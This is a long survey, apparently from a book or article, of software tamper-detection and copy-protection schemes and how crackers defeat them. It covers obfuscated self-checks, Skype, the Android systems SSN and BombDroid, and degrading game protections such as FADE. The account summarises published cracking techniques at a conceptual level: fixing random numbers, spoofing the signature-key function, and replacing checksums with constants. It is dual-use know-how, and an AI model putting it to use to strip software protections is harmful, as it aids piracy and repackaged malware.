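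Defenders have mostly responded by making the data harder to trace. Banescu, Valenzuela and colleagues (2021) tested an automated attack of this kind in *Dynamic Taint Analysis versus Obfuscated Self-Checking*. The attack traces data from the program's executable memory and disables the decisions that depend on that data. They tested it against several forms of obfuscation, which rewrites code to make it hard to understand.

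The protection VirtSC translates parts of the program into instructions for an invented processor and includes an emulator to run them. Its checks read these instructions from a data area instead of executable memory, so the original attack missed the checks. An improved attack got past all of them, but it was slow and its recordings could become too large. Banescu and colleagues then changed VirtSC so that it also translated the checks themselves and mixed them with the surrounding instructions. In their example, one check grew from 2 places in the list of invented instructions to 110. They concluded that such checks are harder to attack, and suggested keeping them out of frequently used code to limit the slowdown.

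Dedić and colleagues propose making every variable appear to depend on every other, so that an attacker who traces one value ends up tracing all of them. Jakubowski and colleagues' toolkit can copy a variable at a random point, overwrite the original and use the copy from then on, which is also meant to hinder tracing.

A check can also avoid reading the code. Oblivious hashing computes a checksum from the values a program produces as it runs, which tend to differ if the code has been altered. Qiu and colleagues search for values computed from code, so their method as described would not find a check of this kind. But when Jakubowski and colleagues applied one round of oblivious hashing to every relevant variable, along with some simple obfuscation, their test programs took 6 to 13 times as long to run. With a heavier combination of methods, the programs took 42 to 81 times as long. Jakubowski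 and colleagues suggest this for code where speed hardly matters, such as a licence check.

### Crashing at once without leaving a trail

A program can also crash immediately and destroy the evidence of where the crash came from. The internet telephone program Skype did this in the mid-2000s, as *Silver Needle in the Skype* (Biondi and Desclaux, 2006) describes. When Skype detected a debugger, it filled the processor's registers with random values and jumped to a random page of memory. The debugger could then show neither a usable call stack nor the place the program had jumped from. Although the crash followed detection at once, it gave an attacker much less help in locating the check than a division by zero beside the check would have.

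Biondi and Desclaux could still tell quickly whether each attempt had worked, and they found another way to locate the detection code. Skype had to create the page of memory before it could jump there, and the page had unusual properties. They used these properties to find where the program created the page, then watched for code that used its address.

Skype also had many checksums. *Skype uncovered* (Desclaux, 2005) mentioned thousands and reported that a modified copy would stop or crash at random. About four months later, Desclaux and Biondi presented an analysis that counted nearly 300, some of which checked other checksums. The checksums varied in detail and ran at random, but they shared a basic structure, so the two analysts could write a script to find them. They then replaced each calculation with the correct answer, which also made the program run faster. As with *Year of the Dragon*,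 the checks no longer detected any tampering, so it didn't matter how well Skype hid its response.

Oishi and Matsumoto (2011), in *Self destructive tamper response for software protection*, proposed a method with no separate tamper response for a cracker to remove. Oishi (2021), in *A Study on Tamper Resistant Software utilizing Return-Oriented Programming*, explains that the program computes a checksum of its own code while running and uses the result to rewrite some of its instructions. If a cracker has changed even one bit of the code, the program writes the wrong instructions, which cause a chain of faults.

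A tracing tool can still find such a check, since the result comes from code and ends up in code. But the cracker can't disable it just by skipping a jump, because the program needs the correct result to continue. Oishi adds that self-modifying code can also resist an attacker who uses a modified operating system to deceive the checksum routine. Some processors in small devices can't run self-modifying code, so later versions use the checksum to calculate where the program should jump next.

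## Android apps with checks and responses that fire at random

A cracker who repeated the same actions in the same copy of Winboard would usually have got the same crash. Two research systems for Android phones make failures less regular, one by using random numbers and the other by using differences between users and their phones.

Both systems try to stop repackaging. An Android app is a single archive file that anyone can unpack with free tools. An attacker unpacks a popular app, changes it, repacks it and redistributes it, for instance through one of the many app stores that Google doesn't run. The changes may redirect advertising income, unlock paid features or add malware. *You Shall not Repackage! Demystifying Anti-Repackaging on Android* (Merlo, Ruggia and colleagues, 2020) cites a 2012 study in which 86 percent of Android malware came in repackaged apps.

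Every Android app must carry a digital signature. The developer creates it with a secret private key and includes the matching public key so that phones can verify the signature. An attacker doesn't have the developer's private key, but Android accepts valid signatures from anyone, so the attacker signs the altered app with their own key. The altered app installs normally but has a different public key. Code inside the app can detect repackaging by comparing this key with the original.

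Unlike the people who downloaded cracks for *Year of the Dragon*, someone who installs a repackaged app may not know that someone has altered it.

### A random choice of response

*Repackage-proofing Android Apps* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2016) presented the stochastic stealthy network (SSN), a tool that adds small detection and response sites to an app's source code. The games it protected received an average of 455 detection sites and 276 response sites. Each detection site compares a few characters of the installed app's public key with those of the original key. The tool splits the site into pieces and mixes them with the surrounding code, avoiding functions that run very often.

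If the characters differ, the detection site changes a resource ID, a number that normally identifies an icon or other file in the app. Response sites check this number later, so it serves as the covert flag. The tool divides the sites into eight groups, each with its own flag. Within a group, any detection site can alert any response site. If each detection site were paired with only one response site, a user might never reach the one that had been alerted.

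The response site then chooses at random whether to change one of the app's variables and what value to give it. As in Winboard, the damage and the failure happen in different functions, but SSN usually causes a malfunction instead of a crash. In a protected Sudoku game, a player might choose one puzzle and get another, or type a number and see a different one appear in another cell. The same input could cause different faults on different runs.

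Luo and colleagues protected 600 open-source apps and repackaged them, and none of the repackaged copies worked properly. However, some crashed at launch, so an attacker would quickly learn that the repackaging had failed, which delayed responses are meant to prevent.

They also gave protected apps to three testers who knew how SSN worked and had one to three years of experience with Android. After 24 hours, the testers had not found 75 to 82 percent of the detection sites and 76 to 90 percent of the response sites in the four apps with reported results. They found fewer sites in each two-hour period as the day went on, and complained that they met different malfunctions each time and couldn't tell where the trouble had started. Other people then played the testers' repackaged versions for an hour, and none of the apps worked properly for that long. The protection slowed the four apps by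 6 to 12 percent.

### How many clean runs are enough

A simple calculation shows why the search gets slower. Suppose a check that the attacker has missed causes a visible failure on a share p of runs. The chance that n runs in a row are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. An attacker who wants a 95 percent chance of seeing the failure has to keep going until this falls to 5 percent, which takes

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

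runs, where ln is the natural logarithm. If p is 0.02, the answer is 148.3, so the attacker needs 149 runs. If several independent checks remain, a run is clean only when none of them fires, and the attacker will see a failure much sooner.

| Checks remaining, each with p = 0.02 | Chance that one run is clean | Runs for a 95 percent chance of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 67% | 8 |
| 10 | 82% | 15 |
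| 5 | 90% | 30 |
| 2 | 96% | 75 |
| 1 | 98% | 149 |

Eight clean runs are therefore good evidence that the attacker has removed at least some of the twenty checks, but poor evidence that they have removed all of them, because a single remaining check has an 85 percent chance of not firing in eight runs.

The last check takes the most runs to find. Suppose the attacker can locate and remove one check after each failure. The first failure takes three runs on average, but the last takes fifty, and removing all twenty checks takes about 188. The attacker doesn't know that none are left, so they then need 149 runs without a failure to be reasonably confident that they have finished.

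A delay makes this testing take longer, because a clean run counts only if it lasts long enough for a failure to appear. Completing 149 runs takes about 25 minutes with a ten-second delay, about 25 hours with a ten-minute delay, and just over six days with a one-hour delay, unless the attacker runs several copies at once. A delay of a few seconds, as in Winboard, is a bigger obstacle when the attacker has to wait through it 149 times, although 25 minutes is still not very long.

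The attacker needs even more runs when p is smaller. At p = 0.01, it takes 299 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing the last check fire.

### Taking the chance out of the check

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, that each run reaches the check, that the attacker can't fix or replay the random numbers, and that the attacker recognizes a failure when it happens. The assumption about random numbers was the weak one for SSN.

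Norboev, Hossain and colleagues (2017) looked for ways round SSN in *On the Robustness of Stochastic Stealthy Network Against Android App Repackaging*. Luo was a co-author, so this was partly a criticism of her own earlier work. The 2017 paper describes each SSN check as running only when a random number falls below 0.01, a figure that the original paper doesn't give. By the formula, an attacker would have to reach the check 299 times for a 95 percent chance of triggering it. But the attacker controls the phone and can make the random number generator return zero every time. Then p is 1, and the check runs the first time the app reaches it.

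Checks in parts of the app that the attacker never visits stay hidden. The attacker still has to search for untested code, but repeating a run now reveals nothing new. Replaying a recorded run also removes the randomness, as does fixing the random seed when repeating a fine-tuning run on a language model.

An attacker may not need to find SSN's checks, because they all obtain the public key from the same Android function. An attacker who makes that function return the original key will pass every check. Luo and colleagues had mentioned one form of this attack but left it outside the scope of their work. Norboev and colleagues concluded that SSN was a very weak defence, and recommended encrypting the checks and using several kinds of evidence of tampering. They also recommended replacing SSN with their own new system, BombDroid.

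### Checks that wait for the right user

A logic bomb is code that stays inactive until a particular condition holds. Malware authors use logic bombs to hide harmful code from analysts. *Resilient Decentralized Android Application Repackaging Detection Using Logic Bombs* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2018) presents BombDroid, which uses logic bombs to hide checks for repackaging.

The tool looks for places where the app tests whether a variable equals a fixed value, such as whether `mMode` equals a certain number. It replaces the fixed value with its hash, a number that is easy to compute from the value but very hard to reverse. It then adds a repackaging check to the code that runs when the test succeeds, and encrypts both with a key derived from the fixed value, which no longer appears in the app. When the variable next has the right value, its hash matches the stored one, and the app can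 decrypt the code and run it.

An attacker who skips the test gains nothing, because the code behind it is still encrypted and the key isn't in the file. Deleting the encrypted code also removes part of the app. If an app has too few suitable tests, BombDroid adds artificial ones, using variables that take many different values.

The decrypted code contains a second condition, which may depend on the phone's model, Android version, location or time. Zeng and colleagues chose conditions that each had a 10 to 20 percent chance of being true on a given user's phone. In one example, the third number of the phone's internet address must be from 102 to 131, which covers 30 of the 256 possible values, or about 12 percent.

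This design has no random number for the attacker to fix. Runs on the same phone are also not independent, which this time helps the defender. As long as the phone's settings stay the same, a condition on them is either true on every run or false on every run, so the attacker may learn no more from testing the same action 149 times than from testing it once. They need different phones instead. If the condition holds on one phone in ten, 29 phones give a 95 percent chance of including a suitable one, and the attacker still has to bring about the first condition on it. An emulator can imitate many phones, but the attacker has to guess which properties to vary.

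BombDroid puts detection and response in the same encrypted block, so it needs no flag to connect them. Most of the delay comes before detection, before the bomb's conditions are met. Zeng and colleagues suggest responses such as crashing the app, slowing it down, filling its memory and starting a timer that shuts it down. The app can also warn the user or notify the developer. An attacker who sees a bomb go off can trace and disable it, but learns little about the others.

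Zeng and colleagues applied the tool to 963 apps and reported detailed tests on eight, which contained between 43 and 263 bombs each. Testers ran a newly repackaged copy of each app fifty times, changing the emulator's settings between runs. A bomb went off every time, taking between 8 seconds and 13 minutes.

Finding most of the bombs was much harder. An automated testing tool ran each app for an hour and triggered at most 6.4 percent of its bombs, with no new ones after 35 minutes. It satisfied the first condition for 27 to 39 percent of the bombs, so the second condition kept most of those inactive. Four analysts then spent 20 hours on each app and triggered at most 9.3 percent of its bombs, even though they knew how BombDroid worked and could change the phone's apparent properties.

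The protection slowed the eight apps by no more than 2.6 percent. Ten hours of automated use of each protected app produced no false positives.

The two results are compatible, as are the top and bottom rows of the table. With dozens of bombs in place, one soon goes off, but most remain after a long search. However, Zeng and colleagues timed copies that still had all their bombs. They didn't measure how long a copy lasted after an analyst had removed the bombs that went off most easily, which is closer to what an attacker would release. Luo and colleagues tested something similar on a small scale in their one-hour test of SSN.

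### An attacker who settles for less

Merlo and colleagues argue that if only a few bombs ever go off, an attacker can remove those few and have an app that works properly in most cases. The attacker needs the 149 clean runs only to be fairly sure that no bombs remain, and someone distributing malware may not care about that. A copy can spread widely without being fully working, although *ARMAND* (2020), which proposes a later protection system, correctly states that an attacker has to remove every bomb to get a fully working copy.

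The objection is strongest when the attacker's tests resemble ordinary use. An attacker can find the bombs that go off most often on their own phones and emulators, but BombDroid uses conditions that vary between phones. A bomb that never went off during testing might go off constantly for users with another phone model or in another country. Without a trial on real users' phones, it is hard to say how much this helps.

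Merlo and colleagues also point out that some keys are easy to guess. The fixed values in app code are often small numbers, mostly between −1,024 and 1,024, so an attacker can try them all. Zeng and colleagues had recognized this problem and rated bombs based on text as strong, whole numbers as medium and true-or-false values as weak. Many of the tests already present in the apps were weak, while the artificial tests were all medium or strong. *On The (In)Effectiveness of Static Logic Bomb Detector for Android Apps* (2021) describes the scheme more favourably, as resilient even if an attacker has located a bomb, because the hash doesn't reveal the condition. But this holds only if the value is hard to guess, so it doesn't apply to small numbers.

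Merlo and colleagues couldn't obtain SSN or BombDroid, so their attacks on both are theoretical. They did carry out a full attack on a later scheme based on BombDroid, whose code was public. They protected a minesweeper game with this scheme, then produced a working repackaged version with all 315 bombs disabled. The bombs all used the same kind of integrity check, so the attackers could spoof every check in the same way. BombDroid may share this weakness, since its 2018 prototype checked only the public key.

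*Resilient User-Side Android Application Repackaging and Tampering Detection*, a longer account of BombDroid by Zeng, Luo and colleagues, adds checks for altered code. In response to the objection that attackers eventually find hidden checks, they argue that the protection holds even when an attacker finds a bomb, because the attacker still lacks the key and will damage the app by deleting the bomb. They tested this version on 1,463 apps and measured a slowdown of about 2.8 percent.

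*Secure repackage-proofing framework for Android apps using Collatz conjecture* argues that earlier schemes were tested only against trivial simulated attackers, built from analysis tools that didn't support the features the protection relied on. This describes one of SSN's tests quite well. Luo and colleagues tried two tools that trace data through a program, and both failed to follow the flag because the app assembled its name while running. They acknowledged that a better tool might succeed. The criticism is less fair to the tests with human analysts, but these involved only three or four people who spent about a day on each task.

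### Letting users trigger the checks

Both systems rely on an attacker having far less time and fewer phones than the app's users combined. Suppose an attacker releases a copy that still contains one check, which fires on 2 percent of runs. The attacker might have needed 149 runs to find it, but if 10,000 people each open the copy once on the first day, about 200 of them will see it fail.

Those failures can also protect other people, because a check that fires on one phone may be enough to stop the copy on many others. Users leave bad reviews, and if the app reports the repackaging to its original developer, the developer has grounds to ask the store to remove the copy. Zeng and colleagues add that Google can remotely delete a malicious app from phones that installed it through Google's store.

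The drawback is that the copy works for everyone else in the meantime. If the 10,000 people open the app once a day, about 5,500 will have had no failure after thirty days. Lowering p to 0.01 makes the check harder for the attacker to find, but leaves about 7,400 users without a failure over the same period. With BombDroid, some phones may never trigger a bomb. If a user reaches ten bombs, each with an independent condition that one phone in ten meets, there is a 35 percent chance that their phone meets none of the conditions. Using the app for longer doesn't change this unless the user reaches new bombs or something about the phone changes.

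If a pirated game fails late, the user gets some free play. A late failure is more serious if the attacker has added malware, which may copy the user's private data the first time the app runs. A check that fires a month later can help get the app removed, but it can't recover the data.

The user who suffers the malfunction may also be the attacker's victim. Zeng and colleagues consider this acceptable, because the software industry already treats pirated copies this way and the check may alert people to a harmful app. This argument works better for a warning than for an unexplained fault, which the user could easily blame on the original developer. Luo and colleagues suggested, as future work, placing warnings in rarely used parts of an app, where an attacker would probably miss them. Even if a warning appeared only once or twice a month, a user might see it and report the app to Google.

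## Operation Flashpoint and play that gets gradually worse

FADE made a pirated game gradually worse to play, whereas the faults in apps protected by SSN came at random but did not get worse over time. The British publisher Codemasters announced FADE in June 2001 and introduced it with *Operation Flashpoint: Cold War Crisis*, a military simulator by the studio Bohemia Interactive.

*Codemasters Declare War Against Pirates* (Thomas, 2001) reported the company's announcement of FADE. A counterfeit copy would look and play like the real game at first, then gradually get worse until nobody could play it. Codemasters called FADE a "second level deterrent". The game also had ordinary copy protection, and FADE targeted copies that got past it.

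### What FADE detected

Codemasters said only that code in the game could distinguish a counterfeit disc from a real one, and that the company had combined its own technology with commercial products. More detail appeared in October 2003, when *New Scientist* wrote about Fade, a system that the copy-protection company Macrovision was distributing. Techdirt's *Sneaky New Copy Protection For Software* (2003) describes the method. CD and DVD drives can correct small errors caused by scratches. Macrovision put deliberate errors that looked like scratches on the original disc, and the game checked for them. An ordinary copy lacked these errors, presumably because the drive had corrected them when reading the original.

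Stanford CIS's *New Scientist on clever new DRM* (2003) gives a slightly different account, in which the game reacts to the corrections themselves, and describes the New Scientist article as vague about the technology. It isn't clear whether the 2001 game already used this method.

A check for scratches detects a copied disc, not altered code. But according to *Operation Flashpoint*, a troubleshooting guide for players from Bohemia Interactive Community, the makers also listed other triggers: cheats, trainers (programs that change a game while it runs, for instance to give unlimited ammunition) and no-CD cracks, which let the game run without its disc. FADE therefore seems to have detected some tampering as well.

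### How play got worse

In *Operation Flashpoint*, some weapons became less accurate or less effective, enemies survived more hits and the player suffered worse injuries. The guide attributes this list to Bohemia, which also said that FADE caused no visual distortions and didn't slow the game. Macrovision's version could increase gravity or make the player's movements sluggish. In one game used to test it, the gun stopped shooting straight and ran out of bullets too quickly. Tan and colleagues called this kind of slow decay "graceful degradation".

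Codemasters never said how long the game took to degrade. In Bohemia's later *Arma* games, the first signs appear after a few hours of play, and the faults then become larger and more frequent, according to Kotaku's *Now this is how copy protection should be done people*.

Small changes of this kind are hard to confirm because players miss anyway. Suppose a rifle hits 60 percent of the time in an original copy and the protection has so far reduced this to 55 percent. A cracker who owns both copies can fire at the same target from the same spot and compare the results. If they accept a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and want an 80 percent chance of detecting the fall, the number of shots they need with each copy is about

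n = 6.18 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two hit rates. This comes to about 1,200 shots with each copy. Once the rate has fallen to 30 percent, 31 shots are enough. The cracker can therefore either test very patiently at the start or play for hours until the difference is obvious.

Gradual decay also gives a cracker little help in locating the code responsible, since nothing crashes. But the hit rate still depends on numbers in memory, and a cracker who suspects those numbers can look for the code that changes them, as with Winboard's pointers.

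Codemasters had adapted FADE from a system in its PlayStation football game *LMA Manager 2001*. Rainier (2001), in *Codemasters Declares A Technology War On Playstation 2 Game Pirates*, reported that it then made a PlayStation 2 version for *World Championship Snooker 2002*, in which strange things happened to the balls. Bohemia continued separately with its own system. In PC Gamer's *Bohemia Interactive's CEO on fighting piracy, creative DRM*, its chief executive, Marek Španěl, said the studio called this system DEGRADE because the name FADE had come from a previous publisher, and had used it in all its releases since 2001. In a pirated *Arma* game, players shot less accurately and occasionally turned into a bird. In *Take On Helicopters* (2011), the picture became blurred and watery.

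### Hiding the check and selling the game

One use of gradual decay is to hide the checks from crackers. Neowin's *Game over for pirates* reported that FADE ran several checks during play and used different methods in each game, and that the gradual faults were meant to make it harder for crackers to find all the code they needed to patch.

The other is to turn a pirated copy into a demo that persuades the player to buy the game. Pirates often say they only want to try a game before buying it, and Španěl told PC Gamer that Bohemia wanted to hold them to that claim by making the pirated copy more like "a real trial version".

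Both purposes favour a late start, since the player also needs time to begin enjoying the game, but they require different symptoms. A symptom meant to hide a check should look like bad luck or an ordinary bug, with no explanation. One meant to sell the game has to be noticeable, and the player has to know that the copy is causing it and that an original would work properly. One Techdirt reader commented that if the weapons in a pirated game misfired for no stated reason, he would delete the game and tell his friends to avoid it.

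Codemasters explained the degradation in the installer, which displayed a notice that original discs don't fade. The guide for players describes a similar message from the game itself. Crackers could therefore learn that a second protection existed and had reason to keep testing after defeating the first, but they couldn't learn from the messages where the checks were or whether they had removed them all.

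Codemasters also wanted to damage the trade in counterfeit discs. A seller could no longer convince buyers who had heard of FADE that a counterfeit would keep working. The publicity could have put off some buyers even if the protection itself worked badly.

### What the makers could show

The only evidence for the effect on sales is the makers' own statements. The June 2001 announcement said that the system in *LMA Manager 2001* had reduced the number of pirated discs in circulation and improved sales. The September announcement said only that Codemasters "believed" this had happened with both *LMA Manager 2001* and *Operation Flashpoint*. Codemasters' development director, John Hemingway, nevertheless said in the same announcement that raids on counterfeit sellers had proven FADE very successful. Neither announcement gives any figures, and *Operation Flashpoint* had been on sale for less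 than three months. Raids might show that sellers had fewer copies of a game, but they would not show that customers had bought the original instead.

Ten years later, Španěl told PC Gamer that he couldn't provide numbers on whether DEGRADE worked, but said that for every three legitimate buyers playing online, Bohemia recorded 100 failed attempts to play with a pirated version. This ratio suggests that piracy was common, although one person could make many attempts. It doesn't measure the effect of gradual decay, because these attempts failed outright.

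He also argued that if only five percent of pirates bought the game instead, the number of legitimate players might double or even triple. The arithmetic roughly works if the 100 attempts came from 100 people, because five more buyers would raise the number of legitimate players from three to eight. But the five percent was hypothetical. Španěl said, when asked, that he had no figures on how many people had bought a game after trying a pirated copy, because people rarely admit to piracy.

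A free demo also lets people try the game, without the risk of degrading a paying customer's copy by mistake. People downloaded the *Operation Flashpoint* demo more than a million times within a week, according to MobyGames' user-written page *Operation Flashpoint*. Bohemia was planning a demo for *Take On Helicopters* when it defended the blurred picture in a statement quoted in Rainier's (2011) *'Take On Helicopters' Copy Protection Degrades Game Quality On Pirated Versions*. Degrading pirated copies achieves more than a demo only with people who would otherwise play the whole game for free.

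There is slightly more evidence that the symptoms were hard to recognize. According to the PC games site DSOGaming, one player of a pirated copy of *Take On Helicopters* mistook the blur for an engine fault and reported it on Bohemia's forum, where Španěl replied. But this shows only that the symptom misled a player, who had probably tried much less hard to understand it than a cracker would.

It is harder to say whether FADE delayed crackers. Kotaku claimed in 2011 that pirates still had no widespread way round it after ten years. But O'Connor reported in *Take On Helicopters' anti-piracy tech defended by devs* that some people already claimed to have bypassed it in that game. Bohemia said that many illegal copies of *Operation Flashpoint* crashed because removing the protection meant changing code in many places. This would fit a program with scattered checks, but the explanation again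 comes from the maker, and the game had plenty of other bugs.

In PC Gamer's *CD Projekt's CEO on Witcher 2 piracy*, Marcin Iwiński of the Polish studio CD Projekt said he thought crackers would eventually defeat Bohemia's method, and that the question was how long it would take them. None of these accounts includes that figure for any FADE game.

### Buyers who saw their game fade

Some buyers of *Operation Flashpoint* complained that they saw the FADE message or similar symptoms and couldn't play. Bohemia Interactive Community's guide records these complaints but doesn't give their number, and it advises anyone affected to write to Codemasters' customer service. In 2003, a Techdirt reader also wrote that his game had occasionally degraded even though he always played with the original disc in the drive. This is one person's recollection, but it is consistent with the complaints in the guide.

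Another reader suggested that differences between drives might be the cause, because protection that relies on deliberate errors assumes that every drive will handle them the same way, and some won't. The game did have trouble recognizing discs on some computers. Owners often reported a message telling them to insert the correct CD when it was already in the drive, and the guide suggests removing disc-copying software or changing the drive's settings. That message probably came from the ordinary copy protection, but a second check of the same disc could have had similar problems.

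Paying owners who altered the game could trigger FADE just as pirates did, for example by using a no-CD crack to avoid looking for the disc. Owners of *Year of the Dragon* who used cheat codes had a similar problem.

A larger group may have blamed FADE for ordinary bugs. According to the guide, some owners of original discs worried that the protection was making their game unstable. Bohemia said that FADE didn't distort the picture or slow the game down, which helped these owners rule it out but also let crackers know which symptoms to look for. That assurance no longer applied to Bohemia's games by 2011, when *Take On Helicopters* blurred the picture and the studio said that performance could suffer too. According to MobyGames, it is unknown whether FADE ever worked, because bugs could make *Operation Flashpoint* unplayable even with an original disc.

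Once people know that a game's protection may secretly make play worse, they can mistake bad luck for protection. At the end of the Stanford CIS post, its author recalls a solitaire game that seemed to deal worse and worse hands after the trial period, until he registered it. He sincerely believed this had happened but couldn't confirm it. The buyer of a FADE game whose aim seemed to be getting worse had similar trouble confirming the cause.

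### The glide and the scorpion

*Batman: Arkham Asylum* disabled gliding completely. On September 4, 2009, a player asked on the forum of the game's publisher, Eidos, why Batman kept trying to open his cape instead of gliding, and so fell into poison gas. VideoGamer's *Batman bug catches out pirates* quotes an Eidos administrator called Keir, who replied that the problem was "a bug in your moral code" and that the copy protection had caused it deliberately to catch people who downloaded cracked versions.

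The player's question showed that they must have had a leaked copy. The PC version wasn't due out until September 15, as Kotaku's *Deliberate glitch foils Arkham PC pirates* notes, and the free demo had no room filled with gas, according to Destructoid's *Arkham Asylum breaks the Bat for pirates*.

This player, too, had mistaken the protection for a bug or their own mistake. But after Keir's reply, anyone could use the glide to test a crack. A cracker could load a saved game from just before the gas, press the key and see within seconds whether Batman glided. If the fault occurs every time, one attempt is enough. The fault also gives the cracker something to look for, since something in the game has to stop the glide. FADE's loss of accuracy was harder to test for, because even someone who knew the symptom had to measure it.

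*Serious Sam 3: BFE*, a 2011 shooter from the Croatian studio Croteam, had an even more obvious symptom. An unkillable pink scorpion rushed at the player and kept attacking. In *Croteam sneaks unstoppable enemy into illicit copies of Serious Sam 3*, MCV suspected that someone had deliberately leaked the copy with the scorpion in it, and noted that Croteam hadn't commented. A Croteam representative then confirmed to de Matos, in *Serious Sam 3 punishes pirates with immortal scorpion*, that the studio had included the scorpion to combat piracy.

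The scorpion showed immediately that a copy was faulty. It would be a poor way to hide a check, but it was good publicity, and a buyer who encountered it by mistake would have known what problem to report. A reader of de Matos's article argued for subtler faults, saying they make it much harder to tell whether a crack is complete, especially without a working copy for comparison. Bradford reported in *Serious Sam 3* that a fix for the scorpion was already circulating.

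But a copy could lack the scorpion and still be broken. DSOGaming soon reported a second trap later in the game, which made the player look up at the sky and spin uncontrollably. Anyone who had tested only for the scorpion could have missed it. An obvious symptom can therefore mislead a cracker if other responses depend on a separate check. Nothing suggests that Croteam planned the scorpion as a decoy.

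About ten years later, the studio General Arcade examined an old version of the game and described more symptoms in *Croteam's "serious" DRM*. Controls reversed at a certain point in the first mission, and changing the key settings helped only for a while. Buildings flickered or vanished. When a check failed, the program also set a flag, which it then read very often. After a varying number of reads, at least several thousand, the game crashed with an uninformative error message.

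General Arcade found only two main checks behind all this. One closed the game at once with an error message, and most of the faults during play depended on the other. A cracker who defeated that second check could remove most of the faults without finding each one. Croteam had varied the responses far more than the detection. General Arcade couldn't reproduce the scorpion, which it linked to an extra layer of protection from Valve, the company that runs the Steam store. The current Steam version no longer has Croteam's protection.

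### An altered copy with nothing to detect

*Game Dev Tycoon* (2013), in which the player runs a game development company, looks like another case of degraded play. After a few hours with a pirated copy, the player sees a message saying that many people are stealing the company's new game instead of buying it. The company then runs out of money and goes bankrupt.

But the developer, Greenheart Games, had released this version itself. GamesIndustry.biz's *Dev cracks own game to track piracy* reports that the studio put it on a popular file-sharing site when the game went on sale. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Piracy affects pirates in new Game Dev Tycoon game*, Patrick Klug, a founder of the studio, explains that he wrote a description imitating those of cracking groups and asked friends to help distribute the file.

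The altered copy did not need to detect anything, because everyone who had it had downloaded it without paying. Crackers had no check to find, and a customer with the version on sale could never trigger the bankruptcy by mistake. For the same reason, the trick did not stop anyone from copying the version on sale.

The altered copy also reported its use to the studio, so Greenheart could count the people playing it, which Codemasters and Bohemia could not do with theirs. On the first day, 93.6 percent of copies were cracked and 6.4 percent were genuine, according to Rock Paper Shotgun's *Payback*. These figures don't show how many of the people who played without paying later bought the game. Many players missed the point and complained on forums that piracy was ruining their in-game companies, and few seemed to find the web page that Greenheart had made for them.

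## Titan Quest and the protection that players took for a bug

Unlike the players of *Game Dev Tycoon*, those with pirated copies of *Titan Quest*, a 2006 action role-playing game, complained that the game itself was broken, and potential buyers could read their complaints. Michael Fitch, creative director at the game's publisher, THQ, gave this account in a post on the Quarter to Three forum in February 2008, just after the developer, Iron Lore Entertainment, had closed. Starwars (2008), a member of another forum, copied the whole post in *Titan Quest producer rants on PC market*, and The Escapist's *THQ Creative Director Opens Up About Iron Lore* quotes from it.

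### Crashes before the release

Crackers released a pirated copy before the game reached the shops. Fitch calls the crack a fairly quick and dirty job that missed a lot of the copy protection. One remaining check was tied to the quest system, so a pirated copy started normally but shut down when the quest began and the check ran. Another check was in the streaming routine, which presumably loaded the landscape as the player moved through it.

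A couple of days before the release, Fitch began to see forum posts calling the game buggy. Many described a crash on leaving the first cave, where Iron Lore had placed a check. According to Softpedia's *THQ creative director points a lot of fingers*, the game dropped players to the desktop without notice.

The check seems to have been delayed, rather than the failure. As Fitch describes it, the game stopped as soon as a check failed, but the check ran only when the player had got some way into the game. A cracker who played as far as the cave could have reloaded a saved game, reproduced the crash and traced it with a debugger, much like a crash at start-up. This arrangement hides a check only from someone who hasn't played far enough to trigger it, and whoever released the copy apparently hadn't played that far.

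By contrast, Hale (2009) wrote that *Titan Quest* was famous for crashing at random every 5 to 15 minutes if anyone had disabled the protection. He was commenting on a bug report for software that runs Windows programs on other systems, and he may have been describing another check or a different crack. Neither account includes a technical analysis of the game.

### What the crashes cost

Fitch complains mainly about the damage to the game's reputation. The game had no large advertising budget and depended on word of mouth, which turned bad before anyone could buy it. Several reviews mentioned reports of crashes. He also suspects that some people chose a pirated copy because they didn't want to pay for a game that might not work. He says the overall effect is hard to measure and gives no figure for it.

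The Escapist reported that Fitch blamed Iron Lore's downfall primarily on piracy, but his post is less definite. He opens by saying he won't explain why the studio closed, and later argues that it might have survived if piracy had been less common. In GameBanshee's *Iron Lore Entertainment Closure Interview*, co-founder Paul Chieffo said the studio ran out of money before it could sign its next project. He agreed that piracy was an indirect reason, since higher sales might have led to a sequel.

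Weak marketing could also have hurt sales. The designer Arthur Bruno recalled in GameBanshee's *Arthur Bruno Interview* that THQ had done almost no marketing in North America. Fitch himself wrote that the game did okay and didn't lose money. Nobody can now separate the effect of the crashes from those of piracy and weak marketing.

### Real bugs in the same places

According to Fitch, legitimate copies didn't crash where the pirated ones did, but the game's patch notes make it hard to be sure. GameBanshee's *Titan Quest v1.15 Patch Released* lists fixes for crashes on entering and leaving underground areas, and for a quest system bug that could crash the game and corrupt quest data. Fitch had mentioned checks at the mouth of a cave and in the quest system. The patch came out about two months after the game, so until then a paying customer could have crashed on leaving a cave because of an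 ordinary bug.

A GamerDad reviewer quoted in Dhruin's *Titan Quest* (2006) wrote in July 2006 that the game had crashed more than any other in recent memory and had reported the DVD missing when Windows could see it. The disc error looks like a false positive in the ordinary disc check, not in a hidden one. An owner who used a no-CD crack to get round that check could then set off the hidden ones, as with FADE. Hale believed that many user reviews complaining of crashes came from people with such cracks. MobyGames' *Titan Quest* claims, without giving a source, that the hidden protection sometimes crashed the game for legitimate users too.

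Fitch also recalls a customer who said he had bought the game and was having the same crashes as the pirates. He insisted that he had installed it on a clean machine and that the programmers were to blame. About a week later he realized that he had forgotten to reinstall an update to his computer's BIOS, the built-in software that starts the machine. Once he reinstalled it, the crashes stopped. The pirates' crashes had made his own hardware problem look like a fault in the game.

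### Who can recognize a covert failure

A covert failure is meant to fool crackers, but a cracker usually has an original copy and can run both copies to the same point. If only the cracked copy crashes, the cause is either a check or a mistake in the crack. A buyer, a reviewer or a pirate normally has just one copy and can't make this comparison, so a covert failure may fool them more easily than it fools crackers.

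Support staff who don't know about the checks will look for a bug that doesn't exist. If they do know, they may suspect that anyone who reports a crash at the cave has a pirated copy, and overlook a real bug there. A list of covert effects, like the one Insomniac's testers had for *Year of the Dragon*, would help them, but each person who has the list makes a leak to crackers more likely.

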